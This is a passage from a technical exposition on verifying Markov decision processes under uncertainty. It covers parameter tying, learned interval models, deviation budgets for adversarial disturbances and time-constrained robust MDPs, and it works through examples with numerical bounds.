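So far, the range of p has been given. If the range is estimated from data, sharing p narrows it, because observations from different states count towards the same estimate. Statisticians call this parameter tying. The verifier finds all transitions with the same formula, adds up how often the system could have taken them and how often it did, and computes one confidence interval for all of them.

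In the lap example, sharing a parameter can cut the number of laps needed for an estimate about a thousandfold. If p is 0.5, the vehicle starts the tenth leg still at risk in only one of every 512 laps on average. Estimating the probability of a push in that state to within 0.02 with 99% confidence takes about 6,600 visits, or about 3.4 million laps. If the ten at-risk states share p, every visit to any of them helps estimate it, because a push on an odd leg and no push on an even leg both have probability p. The vehicle makes about two such visits per lap, so about 3,300 laps are enough.

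If the estimate is 0.5, p lies between 0.48 and 0.52. The interval model then gives an upper bound of 13.5% on the risk over 100 laps, even without splitting.

The usual formulas for confidence intervals assume that the number of observations doesn't depend on their outcomes. In the laps it does, because a push leads to another state that counts. The verifier can avoid this by fixing a number n in advance and using only the first n observations.

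Sharing parameters also leaves fewer quantities to estimate, as in factored models. One benchmark in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) has 59,962 transitions but only 61 different formulas. At 99.9% confidence, dividing the permitted error probability among 61 intervals instead of 59,962 narrows Hoeffding margins by about a fifth. Pooling the observations has a larger effect, narrowing the margins by a factor of √k when k states are visited equally often.

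Tying works only for identical formulas, and many formulas that share parameters are not identical. In one of the paper's examples, a rover on Mars communicates over two unreliable channels. At each position, a message gets through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels and the weights v₁ and v₂ are known but depend on the position. Observations from two positions with different weights estimate different probabilities, so the verifier can't add them up.

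Schnitzer and colleagues combine them in another way. If the data put the probability at one position between l and u, the reliabilities must satisfy

l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u.

Each position gives a constraint that the true reliabilities must satisfy. For every formula, the method solves two linear programs to find the lowest and highest values under all the constraints together, and uses these as the limits in a new interval model. This can narrow the interval even for a position that the rover has never visited.

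In a small example from the paper, the data put both θ and 1 − θ between 0.4 and 0.7. Since 1 − θ is at least 0.4, θ is at most 0.6, and the same reasoning limits 1 − θ to 0.6. Both therefore lie between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas separate intervals would let the adversary use 0.7 for both. If formulas multiply parameters, the method replaces the products with McCormick envelopes, which keeps the result valid.

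Schnitzer and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same 100,000 simulated runs per model, with 99.9% confidence. They evaluated one fixed policy, the one that is best in the true model:

| Model | Tying only | Combined constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Rover, smallest version, success | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Rover, largest version, success | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 |
| Aircraft, largest version, success | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
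| Betting game, largest version, expected reward | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |
| Glider, largest version, expected reward | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76.0 |

The constraints turned a vacuous guarantee for the rover into a useful one and added little computing time. Building and solving the largest version of the model took 2,306 seconds with the constraints and 2,169 without them.

These gains come entirely from narrower intervals. The new interval model still lets the adversary choose different reliabilities at different positions, so the figures include no benefit from coupling those choices in the worst case. A verifier with a fixed policy could also gain that benefit by enclosing the learned parameter values in a box and splitting the box.

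The method becomes slow when a model has many different formulas, and it exceeded the two-hour limit on a betting model with 185,209 of them. A faster version computes a range for each parameter and derives the other intervals from those ranges. It narrowed the betting model's bounds from 13–110 to 25.4–31.7 in 11 minutes. But it loses the relations between the parameters, and on another model it widened the bounds from 39.1–45.4 to 24–687. Intersecting its intervals with the original ones prevents this widening.

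### When the states don't really share the parameter

All these guarantees assume that the formulas are correct. If they aren't, the true system may lie outside the uncertainty set, and a bound stated with 99.9% confidence may be false.

Suppose a robot slips with probability 0.001 on tiles and 0.05 on a metal grate, but the verifier uses one slip probability for both surfaces. In the data, the robot slips 10 times in 9,900 tile crossings and 5 times in 100 grate crossings. The pooled estimate is 15 slips in 10,000 crossings, with a 99% upper limit below 0.003. On a route that is mostly grate, the real risk at each grate step is more than 16 times that limit. More data from the same mixture would narrow the interval, but it would still understate the risk on the grate.

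Such a mistake can sometimes be detected from the data. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that their constraints may contradict one another, so that no parameter values satisfy them all. If the formulas are correct, this happens with probability at most δ, the permitted error, so a contradiction is evidence against the formulas at significance level δ, which a model with separate intervals would never provide.

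They recommend falling back on the original intervals in that case. But in their experiments those intervals already come from pooled counts, which rely on the same assumption wherever two formulas are identical. Pooling can also hide the contradiction, as it does in the robot example, where the tiles and the grate share one interval. With separate 99% intervals, the tiles' upper limit is about 0.002 and the grate's lower limit is about 0.01, so no shared value fits both. A verifier should therefore test the constraints on unpooled intervals first, and fall back on those intervals if the test fails.

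Passing the test doesn't prove that the parameter is shared. After only a few crossings, the grate's interval would be so wide that almost any shared value would fit. If engineers know that a formula is accurate to within some error e, the verifier can account for it by loosening both limits of each constraint by e and then widening each resulting transition interval by e on both sides. The data must then have separate intervals, because pooling assumes exact equality.

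### A guarantee for the next environment

A different approach treats the parameters as random. An uncertain parametric MDP is a parametric MDP with a probability distribution, possibly unknown, over its parameters. Each draw gives one environment, such as one day's weather, and the parameters then stay fixed for the run. The verifier uses sampled environments to predict how a policy will perform in the next one.

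The basic calculation is the zero-failure formula again, with environments in place of visits. If a policy succeeds with probability at least J in each of N sampled environments, then with 99% confidence it does worse than J in at most a fraction ε of all environments, where

ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/N), or about 4.6/N.

With 300 environments, ε is 1.5%. (J is the lowest value in the sample, so it isn't known in advance, but the formula still holds.)

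The guarantee therefore contains two probabilities, J and ε, as well as a confidence level. It does not limit how bad the remaining 1.5% of environments are. If one day in 200 has a wind that always wrecks the vehicle, there is a 22% chance that a sample of 300 days includes no such day.

Rickard and colleagues choose their policy and compute its guarantee from the same samples, and they need to know the parameters of each sampled environment. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) don't need the parameters, because they learn a separate interval MDP for each environment from observed runs alone. They use one group of environments to find a policy and another to certify it, so the certificate is valid however the policy was found.

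Each learned interval model has a small chance of not containing its environment. The theorem allows for this by assuming that a few of the models are wrong, which raises the risk bound somewhat. In the experiments, each model was correct with a probability of at least 99.99%, and the final guarantee had 99% confidence. Most benchmarks used 300 environments for certification, with up to a million runs in each. The last column comes from 1,000 fresh environments:

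| Benchmark | Guaranteed value | True worst value in the samples | Risk bound | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, success | 0.710 | 0.711 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft, success | 0.590 | 0.595 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle, success | 0.777 | 0.785 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Chain, expected steps | 128.0 | 127.2 | 2.7% | 0.2% |

With only 150 environments, the risk bound for a communication protocol was 5.5%. The verifier can also ignore the worst samples in exchange for a higher risk. Leaving out the five worst raises the bound from 2.7% to 5.2%, and leaving out ten raises it to 7.5%. The observed risks for the drone were then 2.3% and 5.7%, so the bounds became less cautious.

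The guaranteed values are close to the true ones because a million runs leave little uncertainty about each environment. Sampling also preserves the coupling, since each sampled environment has one consistent set of parameters. The risk bound depends only on the number of environments, so the drone's 15 parameters don't affect it, whereas splitting each parameter's range in two would create 32,768 regions.

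Finding a good policy is a separate problem. Schnitzer and colleagues tried two methods, merging the training environments into a single interval model and reinforcement learning. On the chain, the merged model's policy took 485 steps on average in the worst sampled environment, and the reinforcement learning policy took 127. On the semi-autonomous vehicle, the merged model's policy had a success probability of 0.785, and the reinforcement learning policy only 0.0002. The certificates showed the difference in both cases.

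The main limitation for a safety claim is that the next environment must come from the same distribution as the samples, so a guarantee based on summer weather doesn't cover the winter. Bounding a risk at one in a thousand also takes about 4,600 sampled environments, and one in a million takes about 4.6 million, however many runs the verifier observes in each.

The problem of long horizons returns with repeated use. For a single day, the drone's guarantee limits the total probability of failure to at most 1 − 0.973 × 0.710, or about 31%. If each day brings a new environment, the chance that at least one of 100 days is worse than the guaranteed value can be as high as 1 − 0.973^100, or about 94%. The bound from parameter lifting holds for every parameter value in the region, so it has no such exceptions, but the region and the formulas must first be justified.

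## What is gained by limiting how often the adversary may deviate?

Some systems follow a well-known model at nearly every step, and only an occasional storm or fault changes their transition probabilities. An interval model of such a system lets the adversary produce a storm or fault at every step. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) instead gives the adversary a budget, under which the transition probabilities may leave their nominal values at most D times during a run.

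### A recursion that counts deviations

Each state and action has a nominal distribution p₀ and a set Γ(s,a) of distributions that the adversary may use when it deviates. Let Vₖ(s,d) be the worst-case probability of failure from state s with k steps and d deviations left. It is 1 if s is a failure state. Otherwise V₀(s,d) is 0, and for k and d of at least 1

Vₖ(s,d) = min over a of max{ Σₜ p₀(t) · Vₖ₋₁(t,d), max over p in Γ(s,a) of Σₜ p(t) · Vₖ₋₁(t,d−1) }.

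The first option in the braces leaves the budget unchanged, and the second uses one deviation. When d is 0, only the first is available. Mannor and colleagues state the recursion for total reward over a fixed number of steps. We get the version here by treating reachability as a reward problem, as before.

The budget couples the adversary's choices at different steps, but the recursion still works because past choices restrict future ones only through the number d. The proof treats the problem as a game in which both players see everything. The controller moves at pairs (s,d) and the adversary at triples (s,d,a), so T steps of the system become 2T moves, and backward induction solves the game.

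The running time is proportional to T · D · |S| · |A| · (|S| + M), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and M is the time needed to compute one inner maximum. For interval rows, the ordering algorithm computes that maximum, so a budget of 19 takes roughly 20 times as long as ordinary robust value iteration. A budget of 0 gives the nominal failure probability, and a budget equal to the horizon gives the interval bound.

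In *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems*, Grover, Zubia and colleagues (2026) ask how many disturbances it takes to break a reachability or safety claim that has no deadline, rather than fixing that number in advance. For a fixed policy, they solve one linear program for each additional disturbance, reusing the previous solution. They also show that the adversary has to keep count of its disturbances. In one example, three well-timed disturbances break a claim, but an adversary that always acts the same way in the same state cannot break it with three.

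### One gust in a hundred laps

The vehicle that flies laps beside a wall hits it if the wind pushes the same way on all ten legs of a lap. Suppose the operator now knows that the probability of a push is 0.5 on every leg, except when the adversary deviates and chooses any value from 0.3 to 0.7. If the adversary never deviates, the vehicle hits the wall within 100 laps with probability 9.3%.

An adversary with one deviation can raise the probability of a push from 0.5 to 0.7 on a single leg. This multiplies that lap's risk by 1.4, whichever leg it chooses. But if it deviates on the first leg, it will usually have wasted the deviation, because some later leg will probably bring no push. It therefore waits for the tenth leg of a lap in which the first nine have all pushed the vehicle towards the wall. Only one lap in 512 gets that far, and in 82% of flights no lap does. The failure probability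 over 100 laps is

1 − 0.6 · (1,023/1,024)^100 − 0.4 · (511/512)^100 = 12.7%.

With up to four deviations, the adversary's best plan is to wait until the legs left in a dangerous lap are no more than the deviations it has left, and then to deviate on each of them:

| Deviations allowed | Worst case over 100 laps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.3% |
| 1 | 12.7% |
| 2 | 16.9% |
| 3 | 21.5% |
| 4 | 25.6% |
| Unlimited | 94.3% |

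Grover and colleagues would call three deviations the breaking point of the claim that the vehicle hits the wall with probability below 20%.

### How large must the budget be?

An engineer rarely knows a strict limit on the number of storms, but may know how often they occur. If the step at time t deviates with probability αₜ, independently of the other steps, Mannor and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ the total number of deviations is at most

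A + (L/3) · (1 + √(1 + 18A/L)),

where A is the sum of the αₜ and L = ln(1/δ). For a 1% chance per step, 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, A is 10 and L is about 3.0, and the formula gives 18.8. A budget of 19 is therefore safe. The formula is slightly cautious, since the exact binomial distribution gives 15.

The verifier must also add δ to the computed failure probability, because nothing limits what happens in runs that exceed the budget. A limit on the average number of deviations is not enough either. In an example from Grover and colleagues, an adversary with the same limit on every run needs two disturbances to break a claim, but one limited only on average needs an average of just 1.1, because it can save its disturbances for the runs where they do the most damage.

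A machine with a single working state shows how the budget affects long horizons. Suppose it never fails under the nominal model and fails with probability at most 0.002 on a step that deviates. With a fixed budget of 19, its failure probability stays below 3.8% however long it runs, while the interval bound tends to 100%. But if storms keep coming at the same rate, the budget has to grow with the horizon:

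| Horizon (steps) | Budget | Failure bound with budget | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 | 3.7% | 86.5% |
| 10,000 | 126 | 22.3% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 1,079 | 88.5% | 100% |

The figures in the third column don't include the 5% for runs that exceed the budget. The budget per step falls from 1.9% to just under 1.1% and can't fall below the 1% rate at which deviations occur. The bound therefore still widens, but much more slowly than the interval bound.

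In the lap example, a budget of 19 deviations helps much less. The adversary can wait for laps in which the first five legs have all pushed the vehicle, which is one lap in 32, and deviate on the remaining legs. The vehicle then hits the wall in such a lap with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With this plan, the adversary rarely runs out of deviations, and the vehicle crashes within 100 laps with probability about 40%. The budgeted worst case is therefore at least that high.

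If storms strike at random, that figure is far too pessimistic. Suppose each leg has a 1% chance of a storm, regardless of the vehicle's position or what has happened before. The probability of a push is then at most 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.502. An ordinary interval model with limits of 0.498 and 0.502 covers every such system, and its bound over 100 laps is 9.7%, with no δ to add. The budget gives a worse bound because it limits only the number of storms and lets the adversary choose when they strike.

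A verifier who trusts the independence assumption should therefore mix the storm's probability into each row. A budget is more useful when the number of deviations is limited but their timing may be unfavourable, for example when an attacker can make only three attempts. If storms last for several legs, one deviation makes the next more likely, so the independence assumption fails and the formula above no longer justifies the budget.

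Sometimes engineers know which steps are vulnerable. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) studies learning when a known, fixed subset of the steps in each episode has adversarial transitions and the others follow one unknown but stable model. A verifier with such knowledge can use wide intervals at the vulnerable steps and narrow ones elsewhere, then run robust value iteration without a deviation budget.

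### Disturbances and estimation errors

A limit on the number of deviating steps suits gusts, faults and attacks, but not estimation errors, which recur at every visit to the affected state. If an engineer has underestimated the risk of a fall at the ledge, the robot faces the higher risk each time it passes, so a thousand passes count as a thousand deviations.

For such errors, the verifier has to limit the number of states whose probabilities are wrong. In this model, also defined by Mannor and colleagues, the adversary chooses at most D states before the start and gives each a new distribution that stays fixed. In the lap example, one deviating state gives a failure probability of 12.8% over 100 laps, close to the 12.7% for one deviating step. Four deviating states give 31.3%, compared with 25.6% for four steps, because each deviating state can cause harm on more than one lap.

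This model is realistic for occasional gross errors, such as a faulty sensor in a few places. Ordinary sampling error makes nearly every estimated probability slightly wrong, so D would have to include almost every state. For small deviations at each step, Mannor and colleagues propose a fractional budget, in which moving a tenth of the way from the nominal distribution to the edge of the uncertainty set uses a tenth of a unit. The algorithm must round the remaining budget to a grid, and a verifier who wants a guarantee should round in the adversary's favour.

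Limiting the number of deviating states makes the problem NP-hard, even if each state's uncertainty set is only a line segment between two distributions. Mannor and colleagues prove this by a reduction from the vertex cover problem, which asks whether D sites in a network can be chosen so that every road has a chosen site at one end or both.

In an invented reachability example, a system starts at a site with probability proportional to the number of roads there, then follows one of those roads at random, so it is equally likely to travel any road. At most D sites are faulty, and visiting a faulty site causes a failure. The system is certain to fail exactly when every road has a faulty site at one end or both. Computing the worst-case probability of failure therefore answers the vertex cover question, even though the controller has no choices and each run visits only two sites.

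A recursion on the remaining budget can't solve this problem. With one deviation, it gives a failure probability of 1, because it lets the adversary see where the system starts and then make that site faulty, whereas the real adversary has to choose the faulty sites in advance. The recursion's answer is still a valid upper bound here, since no run visits a site twice. More generally, if no run visits a state more than m times, D deviating states cause at most mD deviating steps, so a step budget of mD gives a valid bound. A step budget of D doesn't guarantee a valid bound when runs revisit states, as the figures for the laps show.

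The problem is easier when only the rewards are uncertain, because the best randomised policy can then be computed in polynomial time. But engineers often want deterministic policies, which are easier to reproduce and certify. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) shows that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even with two stages and a single final reward that may deviate. The guarantees of the best randomised and the best deterministic policy can also differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

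With uncertain transitions, deciding whether any deterministic policy guarantees a positive reward is NP-hard when just two state-action pairs may deviate. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result. Wu and colleagues prove that the general problem is even harder (Σ₂ᵖ-hard), so under standard assumptions it can't be written as a polynomial-size integer program.

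### What the controller has to see

The recursion on steps also requires the controller to know how many deviations have already happened, because it chooses an action for each pair (s,d). Mannor and colleagues give the example of a helicopter pilot, who can see a storm. They also allow deviations whose outcomes are very unlikely under the nominal model, so the controller can infer the deviation from the outcome. Grand-Clément points out that this differs greatly from the usual robust model, in which the controller sees only states and actions.

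Suppose a helicopter flies two legs and at most one storm can strike. A storm on the first leg causes a crash with probability 0.05. On the second leg, the pilot can cross open country, where the risk is 0.5 in a storm and 0 otherwise, or take a sheltered route, where the risk is 0.1 in any weather. If the pilot knows whether the storm has already struck, the best choice is to cross open country if it has and take the sheltered route if it hasn't. The worst-case crash probability is then 0.1, which is what the recursion computes.

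A pilot who can't tell the two cases apart has to use the same rule in both. Always taking the shelter gives a worst case of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145, and even the best randomised rule only lowers this to 0.136. The recursion's 0.1 is therefore not a guarantee for this pilot.

A verifier can avoid the problem by fixing a policy that doesn't depend on d and removing the minimum over actions from the recursion. Then only the adversary makes choices, so the computed worst case is valid whether or not the controller can see deviations.

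In a simulation by Mannor and colleagues, a shop orders stock for 100 days and a sudden rush of 20 customers occasionally arrives. With a suitable limit on the number of deviations, such as the expected number of rushes, their policy earned about as much as the best policy for a model that included the rushes. Planning for no rushes or for a possible rush every day earned less. These results are averages over 100,000 simulated runs, so they support the choice of policy but don't bound its worst case.

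### Sets that leave few possibilities open

The remaining budget is one example of a short summary of the adversary's past choices. Grand-Clément describes a generalisation called k-rectangularity, for finite horizons in which the system visits each state at most once. For any group of states that the system hasn't visited yet, the adversary's choices elsewhere determine which transition probabilities remain possible. An uncertainty set is k-rectangular if, for every such group, these choices can leave at most k different sets of possible transition probabilities.

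An ordinary rectangular set has k = 1, because past choices never restrict later ones. A budget of D deviations gives k = D + 1, one set for each number of deviations left, from 0 to D. For a floor that is either wet everywhere or dry everywhere, k = 3, because the remaining possibilities are only wet, only dry, or either one. The verifier adds the current set of possibilities to the state, which makes the model at most k times larger, and then runs the usual recursion.

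The number k can be as large as 2ˡ − 1 if the true model belongs to one of l rectangular sets, because the past choices may leave any combination of those sets possible. A steady wind with an unknown p between 0.3 and 0.7 doesn't fit any finite k, because the adversary's first choice fixes p, which can take infinitely many values.

Even a small k may bring no gain, because the adversary only has to be consistent within each run. In the earlier example of the coin toss and the wet or dry floor, the adversary can wait for the toss and then choose the worse floor. No single run visits both places, so the adversary stays consistent within each run, and the worst case is 0.4, the same as for the rectangular hull, instead of 0.25 for a fixed floor. The method also requires the controller to observe the adversary's past choices, and Grand-Clément notes that it is unclear how to extend the method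 to infinite horizons.

### Limits on how fast the adversary may change

Wear, traffic and weather often change gradually, so when modeling them the verifier can let the unknown probabilities change at every step but limit the size of each change.

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, describe the system by a vector of parameters, such as a pendulum's mass and length, and let the vector change by at most L per step. They add the current parameters to the state, and the adversary chooses the next change. With discounting, the recursion converges if the controller observes the parameters. Otherwise, convergence isn't guaranteed, and there may be no best policy that depends only on the original state.

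The experiments use neural-network controllers for simulated robots and test each one against an adversary that is also a trained network. Scores are scaled so that ordinary training gets 0 and M2TD3, a standard robust method, gets 1. Adding the limit on change to M2TD3 raised the average score to 2.9, although the controller couldn't see the parameters. When the parameters stayed fixed, the worst-case scores were almost the same, at 1.02 with the limit and 1.00 without it.

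These scores are not certified bounds, because a trained adversary can miss the worst case. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains controllers by approximating the equilibrium of a game against disturbances that are linked over time, and its results have the same limitation.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to a guarantee. They assume that the controller knows the current model and that each row moves by at most a fixed Wasserstein distance per step. The exact worst case is hard to compute because the limits at each step depend on the choice made at the previous step. They replace it with a simpler problem in which the row n steps ahead may lie anywhere within n times that distance of the current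 row.

This larger set contains every permitted sequence of models, so its exact worst case would be a valid bound. Their algorithm doesn't compute that worst case, because it searches only a limited number of steps ahead and estimates the rest with a heuristic. A verifier with a deadline can avoid the heuristic by running robust value iteration over the full horizon, with intervals that widen at each future step.

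For example, suppose a machine fails with probability 0.0005 per step today, and wear can raise this by at most 0.000001 per step, to a maximum of 0.002. The probability that it fails within 100 steps is at most 5.4%, compared with 18% if the adversary may set the per-step probability to 0.002 from the start. Within 1,000 steps, the bounds are 63% and 86%. The advantage shrinks as the intervals widen, unless the controller measures the machine again and the verifier restarts the calculation from the new value.

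Limiting how fast a shared parameter can change can also preserve most of the benefit of sharing it. Suppose the wind's p may drift anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 during a flight but changes by at most 0.001 per leg. Within one lap it varies by at most 0.009. The product of the push probabilities on an odd and an even leg is then at most 0.5045², so the risk per lap is at most 0.5045^10. Over 100 laps, the certified bound is 10.1%, compared with 9.3% for a steady wind and 94.3% for one that can change freely. If p can change by 0.01 per leg, the bound rises to 20.7%.

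For models without such a simple structure, the verifier can divide the parameter's range into cells and add the current cell to the state. The adversary may then move only to cells that the parameter could reach in one step, and robust value iteration on the larger model gives a valid bound. The cells must be about as narrow as the largest permitted change, because wide cells let the adversary move much faster than the real parameter. If the parameter can change by at most 0.001 per leg, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 needs about 400 cells. A second parameter with the same range and limit would raise the number to 160,000.
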